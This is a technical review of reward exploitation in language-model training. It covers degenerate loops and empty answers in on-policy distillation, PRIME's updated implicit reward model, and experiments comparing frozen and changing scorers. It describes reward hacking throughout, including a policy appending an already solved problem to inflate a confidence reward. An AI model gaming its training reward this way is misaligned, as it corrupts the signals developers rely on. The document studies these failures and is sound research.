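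The argument holds exactly for a student that reaches zero divergence from the teacher over whole answers, since it would write degenerate text only as often as the teacher does. The guarantee is much weaker for a student that is still far from the teacher or too small to match it.

### Empty answers and repeated phrases in 2023

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained students on this reward and ran into both problems. Students, especially small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that scored highly under the teacher. The reward also favoured short answers so strongly that students learned to output nothing.

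Gu and colleagues gave each token its full return, which explains the preference for short answers. The expected reward at every position is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never above zero, and an imperfect student loses reward with each token it writes. If it loses an average of 0.2 per token, it loses 20 over a 100-token answer. A student that always stops immediately loses only 13.8, even if the teacher would do so just once in a million attempts.

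To fix this, they divided the later rewards by the number of tokens those rewards cover, and drew each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. They tested both changes on a GPT-2 student with about 125 million parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion, and measured how much the student's answers overlapped with reference answers. The full method scored 24.6, compared with 14.7 without the length correction and 20.4 without the mixing.

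The divergence from the teacher also fell in the runs without these remedies, even though the students learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings. A falling training loss therefore did not mean that the text was good. In one example, a larger student trained without mixing was asked to list a product's attributes and mostly copied the product's title.

### Long, repetitive answers in 2026

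Most recent work uses the discount factor of zero described earlier. Thinking Machines Lab says that larger factors are more correct mathematically but did not improve results in practice. With a factor of zero, a token no longer loses reward for making the answer longer, and most failures reported in 2026 are overly long answers.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful teacher-student pair with a failing one. In the successful pair, the teacher was the student's starting model after reinforcement learning. In the failing pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model with no instruction training. Training capped answers at 16,384 tokens for the successful pair and 8,192 for the failing one. The table gives results on competition maths problems.

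| Model | Accuracy | Mean length (thousand tokens) | Reached the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9.30 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11.19 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9.72 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3.09 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1.18 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8.16 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

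The failing student became more accurate, so the run would look like a modest success if judged by accuracy alone. Its loss also settled as smoothly as the successful run's.

The bias was present before training. Cui, Yan and colleagues sorted the untrained students' answers into ten groups by average reward per token. With JustRL as the teacher, the highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. One of these high-scoring answers repeated "T 10" 2,043 times until it reached the limit. Larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

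Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, saw a sudden version of the failure in three other teacher-student pairs, with students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At first accuracy rose and almost no answers had highly repetitive endings. Then, within about 30 steps, the share of answers that reached the length limit climbed toward 100%. The share with highly repetitive endings rose to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy on separate problems fell sharply. An ending counted as repetitive if a standard compression program could shrink the answer's last 10,000 characters more than tenfold.

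Larger students can have this problem too. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports longer answers, more repetition and worse task performance in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yet LMSYS (2026), an AI research organization, used on-policy distillation to shorten the same model's reasoning while keeping its performance, with no reward for correct answers. The teacher was a version of the model that reasoned more briefly. The method can therefore make outputs longer or shorter, and the choice of teacher seems to matter a great deal.

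Longer answers can also come with gains in accuracy. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) found that minimizing the reverse divergence gave higher accuracy than minimizing KL(π_T, π), which penalizes a student for missing text the teacher would write. But when training used answers of up to 4,096 tokens, minimizing the reverse divergence left students almost always choosing the same token in a given context, and their answers often approached that limit. One such student's score on a maths benchmark then fell from about 45% to 36% during ordinary reinforcement learning, while the score of a student trained with KL(π_T, π) rose from about 40% to 45%.

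### How a loop earns a good score

The teacher's score for a token depends on all the text before it, including text the teacher would never have written. Thinking Machines Lab describes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a student model treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores where the student's reasoning went wrong, but it did not penalize the incorrect final answer because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

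Repetition is an extreme case of this. Once a phrase has appeared twenty times, a language model can predict the next copy with near certainty. Teacher and student then give it almost the same probability, so the reward is close to zero, the highest average reward possible at any position.

Suppose that the student receives an average reward of −0.2 per token for ordinary reasoning. The teacher is 100 times less likely than the student to write the token that starts a loop, so that token's reward is −4.6, and every later token in the loop gets a reward of 0. Over 1,000 tokens, the total reward is −4.6 for the loop and −200 for ordinary reasoning. Giving each token its full return wouldn't remove the loop's advantage, which disappears only when the student learns to imitate the teacher's ordinary reasoning well.

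Crediting each token with only its own reward makes looping worse. Inside a loop, the average update moves the student toward the teacher's probabilities for the next token. If the student has a 2% chance of leaving the loop at each token and the teacher has a 0.1% chance, matching the teacher lengthens the average loop from 50 tokens to 1,000. The update doesn't depend on whether the answer ever ends. Only the token that started the loop is penalized for it, and Cui, Yan and colleagues average the loss over each answer's tokens, so in an answer of 8,192 tokens that token carries 1/8,192 of the weight.

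Longer loops then fill more of the next batch, so more of the training is on tokens inside loops. Luo and colleagues propose that this feedback causes the sudden collapse. In their runs, repetitive tokens had higher rewards than other tokens throughout training but were at first too rare to have much effect. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of tokens, and Luo and colleagues report that their average reward was four to nine times that of other tokens. That ratio is hard to interpret because the expected reward at any position can't be positive, but the higher rewards for repetitive tokens before the collapse support their account.

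### A fault in the objective or in the approximation?

Some of these failures come from the objective and others from the shortcuts used to train on it. Gu and colleagues derived the exact gradient of the whole-answer divergence and split it into two parts. The first covers the reward for the current token, and the second multiplies each token's update by the rewards of all later tokens. Setting the discount factor to zero removes the second part. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls the remaining part "local supervision" and finds that its quality declines as the student's text gets longer.

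If the student can match the teacher after every possible opening, the shortcut doesn't change the optimum. Otherwise, training with the shortcut can produce a different student. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when the student may be unable to reproduce the teacher, common local losses can be suboptimal for the whole-answer objective.

But the shortcut can't be the only cause, since the students in MiniLLM degenerated with full returns. If a student can't imitate the teacher's ordinary text, an empty answer or a loop may be the best choice available to it even under the exact objective, in which case the objective itself is at fault.

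A very small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a whole answer. The failing student in the table reached the length limit in 99.4% of its answers, and its teacher did so in 2.1%. Taken at face value, those rates imply a whole-answer divergence of at least 3.8, which is less than 0.0005 per token when spread over about 8,160 tokens. A student that copied only the teacher's rare overlong answers would have a per-token divergence about that small, so a low KL is reassuring only if it is low for the whole answer.

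Other failures come from implementation details. To save computation, some developers compare the teacher and student only on the k most likely tokens at each position. *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that a GLM-4.5-Air student trained this way became severely repetitive while its loss fell, although a Qwen student improved. With a different loss, the GLM student showed no repetition. The paper suggests "support escape" as a potential cause. This could happen if the loss adds up π log(π/π_T) over the teacher's top tokens without rescaling. The loss is then lowest when the student gives each of these tokens only 37% of the teacher's probability and puts the rest on tokens that the loss ignores.

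The two models may also use different tokens to end an answer. If the student ends with a token that the teacher rarely uses, every attempt to stop gets a large penalty. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some cases of growing answers to this mismatch and removes it by changing the objective. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) notes that some growth remained after such a correction and describes cases in which the teacher gave high probability to continuing after the answer had already appeared.

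This kind of mismatch could have contributed to the failure of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, because its teacher was instruction-trained. But it would hardly explain why repetitive answers scored best before training, since a penalty of 10 on the last token lowers the average over a 1,000-token answer by only 0.01.

### Repairs that leave the teacher alone

Exploitation can be stopped without retraining the scoring model. Luo and colleagues kept the teacher frozen and prevented the collapse by penalizing movement away from a reference model and adding complete worked solutions to the training data. These changes also raised average accuracy by 7.2%. In SimpleOPD's experiments with another model, a penalty for moving away from the starting point nearly stopped answers from reaching the limit.

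Cui, Yan and colleagues kept the same teacher, prompts and training settings, but ignored answers that reached the length limit. The failing student began to develop the same problem and then recovered, even though only about 10% of its answers still contributed to training. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, and it fell on two of the four sets.

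A student first trained on worked solutions did not collapse and reached 16.4%, though it was also stronger to begin with. It rarely wrote the repetitive text that received high rewards, so training had little of that text to reinforce.

Ignoring answers that reach the token limit is a narrower fix, because a looping answer can also stop before then. One of the untrained student's highest-scoring answers consisted of 2,155 copies of ".slfwith" and stopped after 6,465 tokens, well short of the limit.

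## Why does PRIME update its reward model, and what did its experiments show?

PRIME updates its reward model because its developers expect a policy to exploit a frozen one. In their experiments, a frozen reward model became less accurate as the policy trained, while an updated one became more accurate and led to a better policy. These results come from policies trained by reinforcement learning on token scores, so they are more direct evidence than tests of static reward models. But every policy also received a reward for correct answers, and the developers describe no token pattern that a policy exploited.

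### The argument for updating

Cui and colleagues reason as follows:

- A policy that maximizes a frozen reward model will eventually exploit it, because training moves the policy away from the text on which the reward model is accurate.
- Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers would prevent this, but a PRM that learns from step labels would need new labels for every batch, and these cost too much.
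- An implicit PRM needs only a verdict on each final answer, which reinforcement learning with an outcome verifier already produces.
- Developers can therefore keep an implicit PRM up to date throughout training.

The claim about frozen reward models rests on research into explicit reward models. Cui and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell even though the reward models were trained on pairs of the policy's own answers. Reward models trained on more data led to higher gold scores and less exploitation.

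That setting differs from PRIME's in that the reward models were trained on preferences and gave each answer a single score, which was the whole reward, with no verifier. The closest evidence on log ratios is the decline that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO models, but DPO does not train a policy to maximize a separate reward model.

Distribution shift is only one possible cause of the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues considered a simpler case, in which a reward model's score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Under their assumptions about the noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the measured reward but never fall. Since it did fall, either the noise had a different distribution or another factor contributed, possibly distribution shift.

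Cui and colleagues also cite the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, which trains its critic alongside the policy. This is a weak precedent for updating a reward model. A critic's predictions go out of date whenever the policy changes, but the correct reward for an answer doesn't depend on which policy produced it. A frozen reward model therefore needs updating only if it is inaccurate on answers the policy starts producing during training.

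The claim about computation has better support. Cui and colleagues estimate that labelling steps by sampling continuations takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole answers. They also timed PRIME against VinePPO, which samples continuations to estimate the value of an unfinished answer. Training a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 96 steps took 1.22 hours with PRIME and 13.94 hours with VinePPO. Validation accuracy was 18.8% with PRIME and 18.4% with VinePPO. VinePPO has no learned reward model to exploit, so a developer with enough computing power could use it to avoid the problem with little loss of accuracy, at least on this small task.

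Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that labels showing whether final answers are correct are enough to train implicit PRMs. Adding step-level data brought no further improvement. They also found that the cross-entropy loss works with unpaired and imbalanced data, which suits reinforcement learning because a policy may solve a problem once in four attempts. Both findings come from static reward models used to choose among finished answers.

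PRIME still needs a task with outcome rewards, but any reward between 0 and 1 should work. Its reward for programming tasks is the fraction of tests that a program passes, and the cross-entropy loss can use fractions as well as binary values. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) nevertheless describes PRIME as applicable only to tasks with binary outcome rewards.

### One training step

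Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base on 230,000 answers, most of them to maths and programming questions, and called the result Eurus-2-7B-SFT. Three copies of it serve as the policy, π_φ (the numerator of the reward's probability ratio) and the reference model. Training updates the first two and keeps the reference model fixed. This training used 457,000 maths problems and 27,000 programming problems.

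Each training step runs as follows:

1. PRIME draws 256 prompts, and the policy writes four answers to each.
2. The outcome verifier gives a maths answer 1 if its final result matches the known one and 0 if not. A program gets the fraction of tests it passes.
3. A filter drops prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard, keeping those on which its accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8. For a maths problem, this means that one, two or three of the four answers are right.
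4. π_φ and the reference model read the remaining answers. Each token's score is 0.05 (the value of β) times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities.
5. The cross-entropy loss updates π_φ on the same answers and verdicts.
6. PRIME computes an advantage for each token by adding an outcome part and an implicit part. The outcome part is the answer's verdict minus the average verdict of the other three answers. The implicit part is the return from the token scores, with a baseline subtracted from each score.
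7. A policy gradient with PPO's clipping updates the policy.

The outcome part is the same for every token of an answer, while the implicit part varies by token. Wang and colleagues report an objection to summing process rewards in this way, which motivates a method called PURE. The objection is that process reward models score steps imperfectly, so a sum accumulates their errors and lets a policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

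In the first batch, the reward model π_φ and the reference model are identical, so every token scores zero and the policy learns only from the verifier. After that, π_φ scores each batch before training on it.

PRIME sets the KL coefficient to zero, so nothing in the objective penalizes distance from the reference model. Clipping and a low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 10⁻⁶ for π_φ) only slow the policy's movement. Gao and colleagues' results lend some support to omitting the KL penalty. In their runs, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

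### How an update could stop exploitation

The cross-entropy loss moves the weights of π_φ in the direction

β · ( l − σ(r(y)) ) · ∇log π_φ(y)

where l is the verdict and σ(r(y)) is the predicted chance that the answer is correct. The further the prediction was from the verdict, the larger the change.

Suppose the policy learns to insert a phrase that π_φ overrates. π_φ predicts that answers containing the phrase have an 80% chance of being correct, but only half of them are. When the reward model is updated online, each correct answer raises the phrase's score with a weight of 0.2, and each wrong answer lowers it with a weight of 0.8. The average effect is −0.3, so the reward for the phrase falls, whereas a frozen reward model would keep rewarding it. This correction can start only after the policy starts writing the phrase, and it is spread over every token in the answer.

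Updating the reward model could also help for a reason unrelated to exploitation. The formula above has the form of a policy gradient with l − σ(r(y)) as the advantage. Since π_φ starts as a copy of the policy and learns from the same answers, its first update resembles an update of the policy on outcome rewards alone. In the next batch, a token's score is β times the change in its log probability from this update. The implicit reward therefore partly repeats the signal from earlier verdicts, which might speed up learning much as a higher learning rate would.

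This explanation follows only from the formulas, and Cui and colleagues did not test it. Training on outcome rewards alone with several learning rates would help check it.

### Frozen and updated reward models compared

To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues trained a second implicit PRM, EurusPRM, starting from Eurus-2-7B-SFT. They describe its training data as 500,000 extra examples written by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, but the counts in their appendix add up to about 660,000 answers, eight for each of about 82,000 problems. None of the listed answers came from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, but 44% came from its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base.

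They then compared three runs of about 240 steps each. They recorded the verifier's average reward on training problems, accuracy on separate test problems, and PRM accuracy, which is how often the reward model gave a correct rollout a higher total reward than an incorrect one.

| Reward model at the start | During training | Verifier reward and test accuracy | PRM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Eurus-2-7B-SFT | Updated | Highest | Rose |
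| EurusPRM | Updated | Middle | Rose |
| EurusPRM | Frozen | Lowest | Started high, then fell |

Cui and colleagues conclude that online updating is essential. They present the results as curves, without a table of values. Each setting has one curve, with no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unknown how much of the difference between the curves is due to chance.

Only the two EurusPRM runs isolate the effect of updating, because the best run also differs from the frozen one in its starting model. The missing fourth run would use a frozen copy of Eurus-2-7B-SFT, but that copy would give every token a score of zero, which amounts to training on outcome rewards alone. Cui and colleagues therefore count PRIME's advantage over outcome-only training as further evidence for updating. That comparison shows that a trained reward model is more useful than an untrained one, but it provides little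 evidence about exploitation, since a policy can't exploit a reward that is always zero.

Even the two EurusPRM runs don't show why updating helped. The updated model learned from recent rollouts, but it also received more training, on problems like those the policy was solving and on the policy's own answers. A control could train EurusPRM on the same number of answers from the starting policy and then freeze it. If that model did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from better initial training, which developers could do before reinforcement learning.

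### Why did extra training make the reward model less useful?

EurusPRM led to a worse policy than the copy of Eurus-2-7B-SFT, even with updates, although it had been trained on hundreds of thousands more examples. Cui and colleagues called this surprising in the first version of the paper. They conjecture that starting the policy and the reward model from the same weights greatly reduces distribution shift, because the reward model is then trained only on the policy's own rollouts.

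A later experiment suggests that shared weights matter little. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, Cui and colleagues tried reward models that were updated online and started from Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Only the 7-billion-parameter one could share the policy's starting weights. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 32.0% with the 3-billion-parameter reward model, 32.6% with the 7-billion and 31.8% with the 14-billion. None of these reward models had earlier training on other models' answers, so the result is still compatible with the other half of the conjecture, that such training does harm.

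The size of the reward is another possible cause. EurusPRM could influence the policy from the first batch, while the copy's scores started at zero and grew only as it learned. An implicit reward can easily exceed the verifier's. If a reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being correct and another a 30% chance, their implicit rewards differ by 1.69, whereas the verifier's rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1. Errors in EurusPRM could therefore have had a large effect before updates corrected them. Cui and colleagues don't report the size of the implicit rewards, so this is a guess.

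### Does falling accuracy mean that the policy exploited the reward?

Cui and colleagues interpret the frozen reward model's falling accuracy as a sign of overoptimization. But they measured accuracy on rollouts from the policy in training, so the test changed as the policy improved. A policy may first stop making obvious mistakes, such as losing track of the question, and leave errors that are harder to detect. The mix of problems also changes, because once the policy solves a problem four times out of four, there is no wrong answer to compare with the right ones. The remaining within-problem comparisons therefore come from harder problems. A frozen reward model could lose accuracy for these reasons even if the policy were never trained on its scores.

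The updated reward models became more accurate over the same period, so right and wrong answers must still have differed in ways a reward model could learn. This is good evidence of distribution shift, because training on recent rollouts provided something that EurusPRM lacked.

Exploitation would also require the policy to move toward answers that the reward model overrates. The paper does not report either of two tests that could help check for this. One is to have the frozen EurusPRM score rollouts from a policy trained only on outcome rewards. If EurusPRM's accuracy fell just as far on those rollouts, exploitation would not be needed to explain the decline. The other is to track the implicit reward of wrong answers, which should rise if the policy is learning to exploit the reward model.

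*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization more strictly, as a regime in which raising the measured reward strictly lowers the true reward. In PRIME, this would mean that the implicit reward rose while the verifier's reward fell. Cui and colleagues report a weaker finding, that the run with a frozen reward model did worse than the run with an updated one. The policy trained with the frozen reward model probably did not end up much worse than it began, since the starting model scored 28.8% and the axis of their test-accuracy chart is labelled from 30% to 40%.

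The verifier may have prevented a clearer failure. Its reward stayed in the objective in all three runs, so a policy that exploited EurusPRM by writing wrong answers would have lost reward. Two runs on implicit rewards alone, one with EurusPRM frozen and one with it updated, would show more directly whether updating prevents exploitation. Longer training might also reveal more. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell, so 240 steps may not have been enough for the frozen reward model to do visible harm.

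Neither version of the paper shows answers that the frozen reward model overrated. Neither reports counts of repeated phrases, rare tokens or padding, or compares the wording of answers from policies trained with frozen and updated reward models. So even if exploitation did occur, the experiment doesn't show what the policy learned to write.

### PRIME against outcome rewards alone

PRIME's main result is its gain over training with only the verifier's outcome rewards. Cui and colleagues trained the policies with RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and tested them on five maths and two programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0%, compared with a published 36.9% for outcome rewards alone.

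The published baseline appears to contain an error. The seven scores listed for outcome-only training average 38.1%, which would reduce PRIME's advantage from the reported 4.1 points to 2.9. Either the reported average or one of the scores must be wrong, and both versions of the paper have the same figures. PRIME's scores at step 240 do average 41.0%, as reported.

Cui and colleagues also added PRIME to three other reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, after 240 steps.

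| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 as published, 38.1 recalculated | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

PRIME was ahead in all four comparisons, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is less certain. With RLOO, PRIME's average was 36.8% at step 80, 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240, so the result depends heavily on which checkpoint one compares. Averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, PRIME scored 17.3% against 15.4% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and 49.2% against 43.8% on AMC, an easier set. This averaging makes the test of each trained model more reliable, but it does not remove differences between training runs.

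PRIME also learned faster than outcome-only training. It reached the same verifier reward on training problems in 40% as many steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. Each PRIME step took 680.3 seconds, including 150.9 seconds to update the reward model, compared with 530.7 seconds for a step of outcome-only training. By these timings, PRIME's steps were about 28% longer (Cui and colleagues give 24%), so it reached the same reward in roughly half the time.

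The final model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, trained for 592 steps and averaged 43.9%. It scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the same base model, on all seven benchmarks except MATH-500. This is strong evidence that the whole training recipe works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward model, since the two models also differ in their fine-tuning data, training problems and algorithms.

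### Does the gain come from rewards that a policy could exploit?

Cui and colleagues also compared two uses for the same implicit PRM. Let v(y_<t) be the total score of the tokens before position t, and v(y) the total for the whole answer. In the first use, the implicit PRM only supplies a baseline for the verifier's reward, r_o. In the second, its token scores act as rewards. With no discounting, the advantages are

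as a baseline: r_o(y) − v(y_<t)

as a reward: r_o(y) + v(y) − v(y_<t)

Using the implicit PRM as a reward differs from using it as a baseline only in the term v(y), the implicit reward for the whole answer. Subtracting v(y_<t), like subtracting any ordinary baseline, doesn't change the policy's average incentive. The policy therefore has an incentive to raise its implicit reward only when the PRM is used as a reward.

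After 240 steps, the reward version averaged 37.8% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for the baseline version and 36.0% for REINFORCE without the implicit PRM. Its 1.2-point lead over the baseline version is small for single runs, but Cui and colleagues also report a large advantage in verifier reward on training problems. Part of PRIME's benefit therefore seems to come from v(y), which is also the part that a policy could exploit if it were inaccurate.

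This conflicts with a remark in the paper's appendix. Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based reward shaping, with the running total as the potential, and say that such shaping doesn't affect the optimal policy. That guarantee requires the potential to have the same value at the end of every answer to a prompt. In PRIME it ends at v(y), which differs between answers, so the implicit reward can change which answer gets the highest reward. Right answers would still get the highest reward if v(y) always ranked them above wrong ones, but an inaccurate reward model could favour a wrong answer.

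### Scoring after the update and changing the reference

Two further experiments, each about 350 steps long, varied how PRIME computes its token scores. In one, Cui and colleagues updated π_φ first and then scored the same answers with the new version. They call this a double forward pass, because π_φ processes every answer twice. PRM accuracy went up, as expected, since π_φ had just been trained on the verdicts for those answers. The verifier reward was about the same as with the default single pass.

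A delay of one update therefore seems harmless, although this is little evidence about a reward model frozen for hundreds of steps. The result also shows that higher PRM accuracy doesn't always produce a better policy, which weakens the case for comparing the frozen and updated reward models by PRM accuracy without also considering verifier reward and test accuracy.

In the other experiment, Cui and colleagues replaced the frozen reference model with the policy that had written the current batch. They argue that this choice is natural because the running total is an average over endings that the reference model would write. The verifier rewards were again similar, and Cui and colleagues describe the choice of reference as flexible.

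In theory, the choice of reference should matter a lot, because the policy can gain by moving past π_φ only if the reference is frozen. The similar results suggest that neither policy moved far enough for this difference to show, or that the verifier's reward mattered more. Cui and colleagues compared only the verifier's reward on training problems and didn't report implicit rewards, answer lengths or distances from the starting model, so the results don't show that the two choices are equally resistant to exploitation.

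### Longer runs and an early plateau

The second version of the paper adds an 800-step run in which the reward model was updated during training. Cui and colleagues report stable improvement and a gain of 3.7% over outcome-only training. With 16 answers per prompt instead of 4, the gain was about 4.4%. Training did not visibly collapse in these runs, but there was no equally long run with a frozen reward model for comparison.

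Cui and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and applied PRIME directly to base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both improved rapidly, and the 32-billion-parameter model overtook its instruction-trained counterpart within 16 steps. But accuracy levelled off after about 50 steps, much sooner than when they fine-tuned first. They suggest that this happened because the policy's answers had become less diverse, and leave the question to future work.

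Maximizing a log ratio without a KL penalty could reduce diversity, since it favours a single answer to each prompt. Outcome rewards alone can also make a policy repeat whatever already works. Cui and colleagues don't show a run from the same base models trained only on outcome rewards, so the cause of the plateau is unclear.

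## Do other experiments show that online updating prevents gaming?

Three projects outside PRIME compared a frozen scorer with one that changed during training. In all three, the policy exploited the frozen scorer, while training with the changing scorer stayed stable. None of them used a log ratio as the reward, though. The two projects closest to PRIME updated an implicit PRM throughout training but never froze it for comparison. Other groups, however, report experiments in which a changing scorer failed or a fixed one did just as well. All of these experiments trained policies by reinforcement learning.

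### Updated implicit rewards with no frozen control

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* introduces iStar, a method for training agents, which are language models that act over many steps in an environment such as a website. The agent attempts each task eight times, and an outcome verifier or a scoring model separates the good attempts from the bad ones. iStar then trains π_φ with DPO's loss on pairs of one good and one bad attempt. The reference model is the latest snapshot of the agent rather than a frozen copy of the starting model.

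Each action, including the reasoning before it, is then scored as β times the log ratio of its probability under π_φ to its probability under the snapshot. iStar normalizes these scores by subtracting their mean across all actions in the eight attempts and dividing by their standard deviation, then adds each result to a similarly normalized outcome reward. It uses no KL penalty.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, on a simulated shop with more than a million products (WebShop) and a box-pushing puzzle (VisualSokoban). RLOO uses only outcome rewards.

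| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | not tested |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

In the third environment, SOTOPIA, two language models hold a role-played conversation, and GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10 how well each reaches its goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%.

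iStar's ablations change how it computes and combines rewards, but none freezes π_φ. With one WebShop run per variant, the full method reached 89.1%. Scoring individual tokens gave 82.0%, adding step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and outcome rewards alone gave 76.6%. The paper suggests that keeping step and outcome advantages separate helps prevent exploitation, but it doesn't measure exploitation, and even the variant that added the rewards together beat outcome rewards alone.

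iStar's stability could also come from its reference model. As derived earlier, a policy can't gain by moving past π_φ when the denominator follows the policy. Scoring whole actions may help too. PRIME also updates its reward model, yet on WebShop its progress stalled and its scores fluctuated sharply, which the paper blames on noisy token-level rewards. The main results use each run's best validation score, so they would hide a late decline in any of the methods.

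*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies PRIME's fixed reference model and cross-entropy loss to conversations such as maths tutoring. It is one of the few papers that directly describe token scores during reinforcement learning. In a tutoring conversation, high rewards moved arbitrarily among words such as "with" and "please" from one training step to the next. The total reward for each turn settled much sooner, and from about step 20 the same turn consistently had the highest total.

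A policy would struggle to exploit a preference for "please" that vanishes a few steps later, but this instability also makes the score a poor guide to which words helped. Wang, Chen and colleagues respond by adding up the scores within each turn. One version of their method uses these sums only to divide the outcome reward among the turns, so the policy can't increase its total reward by raising the implicit scores. None of their five baselines uses a frozen implicit PRM.

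### A frozen and a current measure of confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did compare a frozen scorer with a changing one. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a policy for its own confidence and uses no correct answers. The reward, called self-certainty, is

(1/T) Σ KL(U, p_t)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the scoring model's set of probabilities for the token at position t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Self-certainty is high when the model considers nearly all possible next tokens very unlikely.

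This divergence averages a log ratio over the whole vocabulary, whereas an implicit token-level reward uses only the log ratio of the token that the policy wrote. The choice of a token therefore affects the divergence-based scores only at later positions.

One run used a frozen copy of the base model as the scorer, and the other used the current policy. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned around the 100th update to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answer length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. The run with the current policy as scorer remained stable. This is the clearest description of an exploit among the comparisons of frozen and changing scorers, but Zhao, Kang and colleagues present the effects as curves, without exact values, and mention no repeated runs.

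The exploit probably worked because the reward is an average of token scores. If a 300-token answer averages 15 and the policy adds 300 tokens of easier text that average 19, the reward rises to 17, even if the extra text doesn't help with the original problem.

Why the current scorer wasn't gamed is less clear. Training the policy to write the extra problem should make it more confident in that text, which would raise the text's reward. Perhaps the policy also became more confident in its ordinary answers, so the extra text no longer stood out. Fresh labels can't explain the result, because neither run had any. The experiment is therefore evidence for letting the scorer change with the policy, but not for PRIME's remedy of retraining the scorer on verdicts.

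The paper's appendix also weakens the conclusion that a current scorer prevents this exploit. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues applied their original settings to a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and the tendency grew stronger during training even though the scorer was the current policy. The researchers stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 answers per problem. A base model's existing tendencies and the speed of training may therefore matter as much as whether the scorer is frozen.

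### When a changing scorer does no better

Other confidence rewards failed even though the current policy was the scorer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues used the answer's total log probability as the reward, and both answer length and accuracy fell rapidly. Dividing by the number of tokens reversed the length bias, and the policy exploited that reward by writing overly long answers. By contrast, Li and colleagues' frozen log-probability reward, described earlier, improved accuracy. The models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but updating the scorer isn't enough to make a reward with a strong length bias safe.

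Later work also found problems with self-certainty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, and concluded that such rewards eventually collapse however training is tuned. Self-certainty was among the slowest to degrade and did not collapse within one pass through the data. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), self-certainty rose steeply during training on programming problems while performance degraded. A KL penalty slowed the decline but did not fully prevent it. Intuitor's stable run may have ended before a similar decline began.

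The amount of training data also seems to matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training of this kind was stable with up to 128 problems, while runs with 512 or more consistently showed reward hacking. It attributes this to training on one problem affecting the policy's answers to others, so that errors can reinforce each other.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the most direct contrary result. In its experiments, a policy receives a reward when its answer matches the most common answer among several attempts. When the current policy generated those attempts, training could collapse because the policy received more reward for agreeing with itself, even when it was wrong. Training was much more stable, and performance was comparable, when a fixed base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supplied the majority answers in advance.

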